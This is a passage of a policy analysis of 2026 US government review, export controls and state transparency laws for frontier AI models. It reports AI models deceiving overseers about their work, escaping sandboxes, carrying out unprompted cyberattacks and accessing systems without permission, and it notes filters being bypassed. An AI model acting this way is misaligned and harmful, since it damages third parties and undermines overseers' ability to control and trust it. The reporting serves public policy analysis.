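With GPT-5.6, the official's statement is formally true. No order required OpenAI to limit the launch, and Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI also gave a safety reason for releasing the model in stages, writing that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model with stronger hacking abilities. It may also have wanted goodwill in Washington, or feared blame if somebody misused the model.

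But Altman had planned to open the model to everyone, so OpenAI's own caution doesn't explain the change. The request came less than two weeks after the government had shut down a comparable model from a rival that had refused to pause. OpenAI must have considered that the same could happen to it. There is no public evidence that an official threatened the company, and Kessler's remark about "tools" came after GPT-5.6's general release.

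The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Ball's or Conner's. Officials can delay a model whose hacking abilities worry them, and a lab that ignores their request risks losing the model. Neither case shows that a lab needs approval for a model that officials have not asked about. On 13 October, Conner still called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the government had not published the rules that would show how many models it covers.

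### What export law reaches

An executive order tells federal agencies what to do. A president can't use one to make private companies get a licence unless the Constitution or an act of Congress gives him that power. The Supreme Court established this limit in 1952, when it stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills by order. Congress has passed no law that requires a licence to release an AI model, so Trump gave up little when he wrote into his order that it did not authorise a licensing requirement.

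The Commerce Department instead relied on an act of Congress, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Rules based on the act cover goods, software and technology, which here means information needed to develop, produce or use something. They apply when a company sends a controlled item abroad, and can also apply when it releases technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Lawyers call such a release a "deemed export" because it counts as an export to that person's home country.

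Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the export-control bureau privately tell one company that it needs a licence. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told Congress that these letters do not need their formal approval. The government can therefore act within hours, and the company's competitors and customers may not learn the terms.

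Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis for concern about this risk, but it knows of no precedent for using the second power to restrict all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose.

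The government would have more trouble showing that using a model is an export. When a customer abroad sends a question and gets an answer, the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's computers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to let the bureau regulate remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau doesn't have this power yet.

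Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to point to the danger of distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A foreign lab could then gain much of the model's ability without seeing the weights. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software, which programmers write as source code and a computer turns into object code that it can run. Giving a foreigner in the United States the object code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

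This comparison is persuasive as long as distillation is also slow and inefficient, but Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese labs have used distillation to extract Claude's abilities. The company would have found it awkward to play down that danger in court.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that the government could instead argue that a model's answer is itself controlled technology if it contains, for example, information needed to build a restricted item. This would avoid the problem of access, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

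The order had a stronger legal basis where it applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, because some of them work directly with the weights, and letting them do so probably counts as releasing technology. A narrower order covering only these employees would have been easier to defend and could still have disrupted the company's work. Anthropic could have argued that the rules exempt widely disseminated software, which Fable 5 arguably was.

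Sanctions law might not have worked better. The Treasury already uses it to block certain cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred the government from using it to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

### Why the labs did not go to court

Anthropic had plausible legal arguments, but it negotiated with the government rather than suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued instead. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority under the law. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so most of what the lawsuit challenged was no longer in effect.

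A lab in Anthropic's position would have had trouble winning any faster. Judges can suspend an order within days, but they are reluctant to overrule the government on national security. The 2018 act also exempts export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging federal agencies in court, so a lab would have to show that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Meanwhile, it would have to negotiate with the same officials to get its model back. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and already fighting the Pentagon in court.

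OpenAI had even less reason to sue, because the government had issued no order for a judge to overturn. Before suing, it would have had to refuse the request, launch the model and wait to see whether the government acted.

A victory would also have helped a lab's competitors as much as the lab itself, because a ruling that remote access is not an export would protect OpenAI, Google and every other American lab. Only the lab that sued would pay the legal costs and anger officials, so each lab has a reason to leave the lawsuit to somebody else. This could change if an order lasted six months, because a lab could then lose more by waiting than by suing.

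## Whether the prospect of review changes release decisions

After June 2026, every frontier lab knew that officials could delay a model or take one off the market. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. They told customers to prepare for later launches and warned that a lab that stayed out of the voluntary process could be at a disadvantage when competing for government contracts.

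It is much harder to show that the prospect of review changed what the labs did. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in response to a request from officials, not the mere prospect of a review. When labs held back other models in 2026, they mostly cited their own safeguards and test results.

### Six possible responses

A lab that expects a review could respond in at least six ways, and each would leave different evidence:

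- It could add review time to its schedule. Its internal plans would show a finished model waiting for officials, with no other work left to do on it.
- It could strengthen its safeguards before submitting the model. Its records would show extra work that it began because of what it expected officials to test.
- It could release the model to partners first. This would count as a response to review only if the lab had otherwise planned to release the model to everyone.
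- It could keep the model for internal use, which the 30-day window never covers. The sign would be a lab that sits on a model it considers safe enough to sell.
- It could submit late, or submit only some of its models. Officials' logs would show very short reviews, or no review at all of a model that later turned out to be above the threshold.
- It could rush a release before a rule takes effect. Launches would bunch up before the date, with less testing than earlier models had.

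The prospect of review could make releases more careful by leading labs to allow more time for review and strengthen safeguards. But labs might instead submit late or rush to beat a deadline, so review could change their behaviour a great deal and still do harm.

Nearly all the evidence on whether the prospect of review changes release decisions is in lab or government files. Outsiders can see when a model came out, who could use it and what the lab said about it.

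### The releases of April to December 2026

The table lists major releases and models that labs withheld. Officials may have reviewed a model marked "unknown", because neither they nor the lab has to disclose a review.

| Model | Date | Did US government testers see it first? | Delay or staging | Reason the lab gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | Early April | Unknown | Selected partners only | Wider access depended on better safeguards |
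| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes | Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 for partners; Fable 5 withdrawn from 12 June to 1 July | Risky abilities in hacking and biology; for the withdrawal, export controls |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | 26 June | Yes | About 20 companies first, everyone from 9 July | A request from officials |
| Google: 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
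| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September for Mythos 5.1 | Unknown | Fable 5.1 for everyone, Mythos 5.1 for vetted users | Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Delayed, then security partners first | Stronger safeguards after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
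| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld on 28 September | Unknown | Planned October launch cancelled | Below the company's own safety standard |
| Google: Gemini 4 Carbon | Late October | Unknown | Network defenders first | Unknown |
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Unknown | Fable 5.2 for everyone, Mythos 5.2 for vetted users | Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | By 17 November | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
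| Anthropic: unnamed frontier models | Pause disclosed on 30 November | Unknown | General release postponed | Filters against misuse not yet good enough |
| xAI: Grok models | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

xAI agreed in May to let CAISI evaluate its models before release, so officials may well have seen some of them.

Labs released models in stages both before and after the June order. That alone makes staging poor evidence of an effect.

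### Anthropic held back Mythos before there was an order

Anthropic had strictly limited access to Claude Mythos Preview since early April, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's partners used the model to look for flaws in their own software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found and fixed 271 flaws before the public could use the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic said at the time that broader access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards.

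Anthropic could not have restricted the model because of a review under the executive order. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) cites a New York Times report from 4 May that the administration was still only considering such an order. Anthropic might have guessed in April that officials would react badly to a model that could break into other people's computers. But it would also have had to answer to customers, courts and the press if criminals had used the model, and that is enough to explain the restriction.

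The influence may even have run in the other direction. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Anthropic says it had worked closely with officials for ten weeks as they developed the order's approach. The order's plan for trusted partners resembles what Anthropic's partners had been doing since April.

The stronger safeguards on Fable 5 are harder to interpret. In the month before the June launch, while the White House was drafting its order, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. It also set the model's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic may have done this because it expected a strict review, or because it had promised better safeguards in April and now wanted to sell the model.

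After the export controls, Anthropic added another filter, which blocked harmless requests even more often during ordinary programming. Government action clearly changed the product in this case, but that action came after the launch.

In early testing, Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the protection is as robust as before. If so, its engineers made the filters more accurate, and the drop isn't evidence either way about whether Anthropic is worried about officials.

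### OpenAI was delaying Astra anyway

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a lab submitting a model under the new arrangements. Sam Altman told Axios that the review was productive and that OpenAI did not have to take part. "But we of course did it," he said, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*.

OpenAI might have done it without the order. It had been giving government testers access to its major models since the 2024 agreements. The events of June made refusing riskier, but this case does not establish that they changed the company's decision.

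The review does not seem to have changed the model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). The prospect of review could still have had an effect, since OpenAI could have fixed in advance whatever it thought officials would object to.

Altman also said the release had taken longer than he had hoped. OpenAI had a reason for the delay that was unrelated to review. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some research and training, including work on Astra, although Astra had not been involved in the break-in. It then added safeguards to Astra, as Insider.gr's *GPT-6 Astra* reports.

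A review delays a launch only if it finishes after the other preparations. If a 30-day review starts on the same day as 40 days of work on new safeguards, it adds nothing to the schedule, but if the safeguards take only 10 days, it adds 20. If officials had Astra for the full 30 days before its launch on 3 September, they would have received it around 4 August, when OpenAI was still dealing with the consequences of the break-in. The review may therefore not have delayed the launch.

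The staged launch is also hard to attribute to the prospect of review. OpenAI gave Astra first to members of Daybreak, its security programme, and planned to release it to paying ChatGPT users within days. The order envisages partners getting access first, but Daybreak already existed, and OpenAI had rated Astra as its first model with "critical" hacking abilities.

Later tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, published on 28 September, found that Astra spontaneously carried out cyberattacks in simulations. It did so at significantly higher rates than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Either the American testers did not look for this behaviour, or they saw it and asked for no changes.

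The first explanation is plausible, because the order's threshold depends on how well a model can hack, not on whether it hacks without being told to. A lab preparing for such a review has much more reason to block misuse by customers than to work on the model's own conduct. Semafor's *View* argues that the real use of the reviews is to give the government a head start on what is coming. If officials mainly want time to prepare their own defences and attacks, they may have little interest in changing the model.

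### Pauses that a release review doesn't explain

Some of the most expensive delays of 2026 affected training and internal use. The order gives officials no authority over either, so a lab can't have paused training simply to get a model through the 30-day review.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that, along with its two-week pause in August, OpenAI tightened the sandboxes, or sealed test environments, in which its models work. In September, a model that was not supposed to have internet access found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused a second time, stopping training of its most capable models on 20 September and resuming on 1 October.

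The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra was separate from the September pause, which the Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) attributes to a different model. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure how well a model follows what people want, and was more deceptive about what it had done. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) takes these details from the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

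Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks. This specific technical explanation fits what the British testers found in the previous version. It also concerns honesty and obedience, which the order's hacking threshold does not measure.

OpenAI had other reasons to look careful that week. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without more safeguards, and the company was apologising to Australia because its models had accessed government websites without permission. Fear of what governments might do next could have influenced OpenAI even if the review did not.

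OpenAI has since begun requiring an internal review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Outsiders can't see how often these reviews stop a model.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would start training its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei called this a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. The company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and building restricted computing clusters from which a model would be harder to steal. Amodei said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

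Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some finished models. This was separate from its six-week delay to the start of training. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* distinguishes the two delays, but Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrongly applies the six weeks to the release. Amodei did not say how long the releases would be postponed. He said the filters against misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

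Fear of government action explains the postponed releases better than it explains anything else on the list. In June, Anthropic had lost Fable 5 for 19 days under a government order because researchers found a way past its filters. After that, any company would hesitate to launch a stronger model with filters it did not trust, whatever reason it gave in public. Fear of government action is a poor explanation for the training delay and the limits on staff, because neither would have helped Anthropic avoid another such order.

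Anthropic's finances and the politics of AI had also changed since the spring. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, and the offering raised $81 billion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It could now afford a delay more easily. Johnson adds that voters' anger about AI had helped shape the November elections, and that the leader of the House Democrats had promised to prioritize regulation. A lab that expected Congress to regulate training might want to show that it was already acting responsibly, especially since Amodei was proposing such a law in the same essay.

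Employees' doubts are another possible cause. On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

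Axios reported that staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These employees were afraid of the models rather than of officials, but from outside, the policy would look the same as a lab hiding its best models from reviewers. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### Early access can be a lab's own best choice

A lab may have good reasons to give defenders a model first even if no official asks. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) treat the decision as a game between a lab, defenders and attackers. The lab chooses how many weeks to give a new model to defenders alone. Defenders and attackers then race to find and use software flaws.

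Each side can attempt one step a week, and a better model makes each attempt more likely to succeed. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. Once a patch is out, they can also study it to find the flaw.

The average wait for a step is one divided by its weekly chance of success. Landolt and colleagues estimate that someone using Mythos Preview has a 31% chance per week of finding a given flaw and a 26% chance of then turning it into an exploit. For defenders, the chance is 31% for writing the patch and 37% for testing it. Shipping takes one week. Adding up the waits, and using the corresponding estimates for the older Claude Opus 4.6, gives these averages for a single flaw:

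| Who has Mythos Preview | Attackers have an exploit after | Defenders ship a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Everyone | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the new model to everyone speeds up both attackers and defenders, but it increases the attackers' lead from about 1.5 weeks to 3.1 weeks. Giving it only to defenders puts them 1.5 weeks ahead, as long as attackers have to wait long enough for the model.

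In the game, the lab's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a penalty for every week it withholds the model from the public. Landolt and colleagues examined four upgrades from one model to a better one, such as from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. For each upgrade, they drew 150 sets of weekly probabilities from their estimates and calculated the lab's best policy. Giving defenders early access was best in 80% to 95% of the draws. For Mythos Preview, the median early-access period was 12 weeks with one contested flaw. With two flaws and the central estimates, the best period was 24 weeks.

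These percentages are less reliable than they look, because nobody has measured the weekly chances. Landolt and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.1, play five security experts, who estimated the chances from benchmark results and the labs' system cards. The 150 draws reflect only how much the five simulated experts disagreed. If GPT-5.1 is wrong about how patching works in a large company, all five probably make the same mistake, and more draws would not reveal it.

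Other features of the game favour early access. The researchers set the weekly cost of delay within a range where the best length for the window was not obvious, but a high enough cost would make immediate release the best policy. They also count all the defenders' losses as losses to the lab, whereas a real lab bears only part of them because of the hazard externality. The game also has no rival lab that could end the defenders' head start at any time by releasing an equally good model.

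Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds a related model that allows for such substitutes. Early access gives defenders an exclusive head start only if they have their protections in place before the public release, and also before attackers get a comparable model elsewhere. If each event is equally likely to happen at any moment, the probability of success is:

head start = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × w))

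Here d is the rate at which the chosen defenders finish, a is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and w is the window's length in years. In Commey's baseline, attackers need just over a year on average, so a is 0.95. Suppose the defenders need three months on average, so d is 4. A 13-day window like the one for GPT-5.6 would then succeed 13% of the time, a 30-day window 27% of the time, and a 24-week window 73% of the time.

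Two weeks is therefore very little time if the aim is to let companies repair their software. Anthropic has restricted access to hacking abilities much more, since it has never released the Mythos versions with looser safeguards to everyone. Neither policy is much evidence about the effect of review, because a lab that followed the advice of Landolt and colleagues would give defenders early access with or without government review.

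### Late, selective or hurried releases

Labs have some room to choose which models they submit. In June, Anthropic promised officials early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. That wording leaves the company to judge which models qualify. Semafor cites a Politico report that the White House's vetting would cover only the top products of American developers, not cheaper AI software.

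Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 show how hard it is to detect a selective submission. Help Net Security reports that Britain's AI Security Institute and two evaluation groups, METR and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release, but it names no American agency. American officials probably did see the model, however. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, against 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled, so Anthropic could hardly have argued that the model was no advance. Skipping the review would also have put the company's June deal with the Commerce Department at risk.

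There is also no good evidence that companies rushed releases to beat the new rules. Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week after Trump signed the order, and OpenAI began its limited launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, both before the White House finalized the framework in August. But both companies had already shown officials their models, and because the framework was voluntary, they had no hard deadline to beat. A law that made testing compulsory from a fixed date would provide much better evidence of whether companies rush releases to avoid review.

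Commercial deadlines can also explain a hurried launch. Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's first frontier release since the company called for the industry to slow down, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*. It came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading. If a lab released a model shortly before a new rule and also shortly before a share sale or a rival's launch, it would be similarly unclear whether the rule had affected the timing.

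### Why the cause is so hard to find

The models that worry officials also worry the labs. If a new model is much better at hacking than earlier ones, the government wants to see it, the lab's own testers warn about it, and insurers and customers ask questions. All of them may push for a later release at the same time.

Comparing the labs' conduct before and after the order doesn't separate these pressures, because several labs disclosed security incidents around the time the White House finalized the review framework in August. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Anthropic reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organizations, and Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents in August and September, according to KTVU's timeline.

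The reasons labs give for their release decisions may be self-serving. A company that says it waited for its own safeguards looks responsible and avoids suggesting that it needs the government's permission, while one that blames officials can reassure customers that nothing is wrong with the product. OpenAI did something like this when it announced the limits on GPT-5.6, though there is good evidence that officials had asked for them. The government also has a reason to play down its influence, since it insists that it does not license models.

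A better test would compare models just above the hacking threshold with models just below it. Both groups would come from the same labs and face the same competitors, lawsuits and scandals, but only the models above the threshold would face review. If the reviewed models came out later or with stronger safeguards, review would be a likely cause. Labs might also hold a model's hacking score just under the threshold, which would produce an unusual cluster of models there. Researchers can't run this test while the threshold is classified and the list of reviewed models is secret.

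### What drug-review deadlines can teach

Researchers have studied a similar question for medicines, using the decision dates that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes. Since 1992, the agency has collected fees from drug companies and, in return, tried to meet target deadlines for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his co-authors examined how these deadlines affected the decisions.

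In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay, Moffitt and Nall found that drug approvals piled up just before the FDA's review deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, including market withdrawals and severe new warnings. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines may have cut short the last stage of discussion. FDA officials had disputed the data behind an earlier version of the finding, which Carpenter published with Zucker and Avorn in 2008.

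A time limit can make reviewers less careful, even if they have the power to say no. For AI, this applies most directly to De Mooy's proposal that a lab be free to release a model when the review period ends. Testers would then be in much the same position as an FDA reviewer the week before a deadline, but with far less data.

The comparison has limits. The FDA has to approve a drug before anyone can sell it, whereas officials who review an AI model cannot approve or reject its release. Drug companies must also submit evidence from clinical trials, and doctors report side effects for years afterwards. Carpenter and his colleagues could study hundreds of drugs, but there have been only about a dozen major AI releases since April.

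Their research is also about how a deadline affects the reviewers, so it doesn't show whether a company that expects a review prepares a safer product. To learn that about AI, researchers would need to know when each lab submitted a model, what it changed before and during the review, when it released the model and what went wrong afterwards. The public often learns only the release date.

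## What the law makes labs publish

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why companies might reveal their products' faults even if no law required it. If buyers assume the worst about a seller who keeps quiet, every seller except the worst gains by publishing the facts. AI safety rarely meets the conditions this argument depends on, and that is the main economic case for requiring labs to publish.

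### When silence gives a lab away

Suppose three labs have each tested a model for safety. A customer who knew the results would pay Lab A $90,000 a year, Lab B $60,000 and Lab C $30,000. The customer knows these three values, but not which lab each belongs to. If none of the labs publishes its results, the customer offers each the average, $60,000.

Lab A can do better by publishing its results and charging $90,000. The customer then knows that a silent lab must be B or C and offers $45,000, so Lab B publishes too and gets $60,000. Lab C gains nothing by publishing, because everyone can now work out its results.

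This stops working if nobody can check the results. Lab C can then publish the same favorable report as Lab A, so customers stop believing reports and go back to offering everyone $60,000. Outsiders can test a released model, but usually not the version without safeguards that the lab tested. Models that a lab uses only internally are even harder to check, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues acknowledge in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

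Customers also have to care about the results. A bank has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help a stranger make a biological weapon. If Lab A's better results are worth only $2,000 more to the bank than average ones, and publishing them costs $5,000 in staff time, Lab A won't publish them, and neither will the other labs publish theirs. Business customers who press for disclosure tend to ask about training data rather than weapons.

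Publishing can also help rivals and attackers. If publishing costs each lab $20,000 in lost secrets, Lab A still publishes, because it keeps $70,000. Lab B would keep only $40,000, so it stays silent and takes $45,000 instead. Customers then can't tell it from Lab C. If the cost rises above $30,000, Lab A stays silent too.

Finally, customers have reason to be suspicious of a lab's silence only if they know it has run the test, so a lab that expects a bad result can skip the test. Charnock and colleagues note the concern that pressure to publish could discourage labs from examining their own practices too closely. A law that only required labs to publish existing results would make this problem worse, so the law also needs to require the tests.

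### Three states, nearly the same law

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier models, and large parts of the three texts are identical. California's text comes from AGORA's archive of AI laws, where it is titled *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The other two are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

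All three cover any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are far above that revenue threshold.

The laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition excludes a chatbot that encourages one user to commit suicide.

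| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed on 6 July 2026; registration starts on 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits a year later |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and justify any material change within 30 days | The same, but the framework must go into detail | The same as California |
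| Report on each new model | Due by the day of deployment | The same | The same, with machine-readable summaries |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the lab sets | The same, but officials must agree to another schedule | The same as New York |
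| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous channel | No provision in the act | Protection for safety staff and an anonymous channel |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Enforcement | No publicly known penalty | Not yet possible | Not yet possible |

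In all three states, a lab that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table, which apply only to large developers.

Earlier drafts of California's law were stricter. Lawmakers dropped independent audits planned from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. A California State Assembly analysis shows that later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported the bill.

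New York similarly revised its bill after it had become law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. The version she signed on 27 March 2026 replaced most of the original text with California's wording.

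New York added an office in its Department of Financial Services, paid for by the large developers. The office can write rules that require further reports or publications, so New York could tighten its law without another vote. Large developers must also register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, or pay $1,000 a day. They register their owners, addresses and contacts, not safety test results, so registration is less like a licence than it sounds. Illinois has a similar register.

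Illinois is the first state to require labs to be audited, a requirement that California had dropped, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The lab chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor may read everything the lab blacked out in its published documents. The lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

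The audit checks only whether the lab obeyed the law's rules on frameworks and publication. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a lab that fully followed a weak framework. The audit still addresses part of the verification problem, because the auditor can find out whether the tests in a system card took place.

The whistleblower rules also help with verification. In California, an employee who works on the risk of critical incidents can report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a superior. If the employee proves that the report contributed to their dismissal, the lab must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Other employees have only California's general whistleblower law, though an engineer on an ordinary product team may be the first to notice a model misbehaving.

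### What labs must publish with a new model

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report with each new model, and a system card can serve as that report. The report must state basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how involved outside evaluators were.

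In 2025, Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after opening the model to the public, and xAI took 42 days with Grok 4. Both delays would now break the law if the models were above the computing threshold. Calling a release "experimental" would not postpone the deadline, because the duty to publish begins when a lab makes the model available for outsiders to use.

The same definition covers staged releases. A lab that gives a model to 20 trusted partners has deployed it, so the report is due then, even if general release is months away. Giving a model to government testers doesn't count as deployment, because the law exempts access given mainly for development or evaluation. A lab might call its partners evaluators, but that would be hard to defend if they were using the model to repair their own software.

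Labs keep more discretion over updates. They must publish a new report only for a "substantially modified" model, and each lab's own framework explains how it decides what counts. Labs now release new versions every few weeks, and this decision determines how many of them require a new report.

It is hard to measure whether system cards have improved since SB 53 took effect. Stanford's latest transparency scores date from December 2025, just before the law. Between the Future of Life Institute's gradings before and after the law took effect, some grades rose and others fell, and its criteria cover much more than the law does. European rules on general-purpose models also pushed labs to publish more in the same period. The clearest documentary evidence of the law's effect is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The law led OpenAI to produce it, but the framework doesn't show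 that OpenAI tests its models any differently.

### Punishing false claims

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. This addresses the weakness in the three-lab example. If Lab C would face a heavy penalty for copying Lab A's report, customers have a reason to believe Lab A.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is small for a frontier lab. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. If a false claim brought a lab $50 million in extra sales and had a one-in-five chance of leading to the maximum penalty, the expected penalty would be only $200,000. The ban therefore deters false claims mainly because a lawsuit would let state lawyers demand internal documents, and customers and employees would hear about it.

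The law also gives labs a reason to make vague promises, which its supporters did not want. A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so the state can sue over any firm promise the developer breaks. A promise of "30 days of outside testing before every release" is much easier to break than one of "outside testing where appropriate." Customers ought to treat vague wording like silence and assume the worst, but they will do so only if they care about the lab's safety practices.

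Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. There is no evidence that the law was the reason, but it did nothing to prevent the change. The law lets a lab weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

New York requires frameworks to go into detail, which may limit vagueness, depending on how strictly its office interprets "detail." All three laws also exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, which should help because a lab can publish an honest estimate without fearing a penalty if it turns out to be wrong.

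The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would shield developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms, unless they caused the harms intentionally or recklessly. This would give labs a strong reason to publish something. It would also remove much of the threat of liability that makes them careful, which would benefit careless labs most.

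### California's suit against OpenAI

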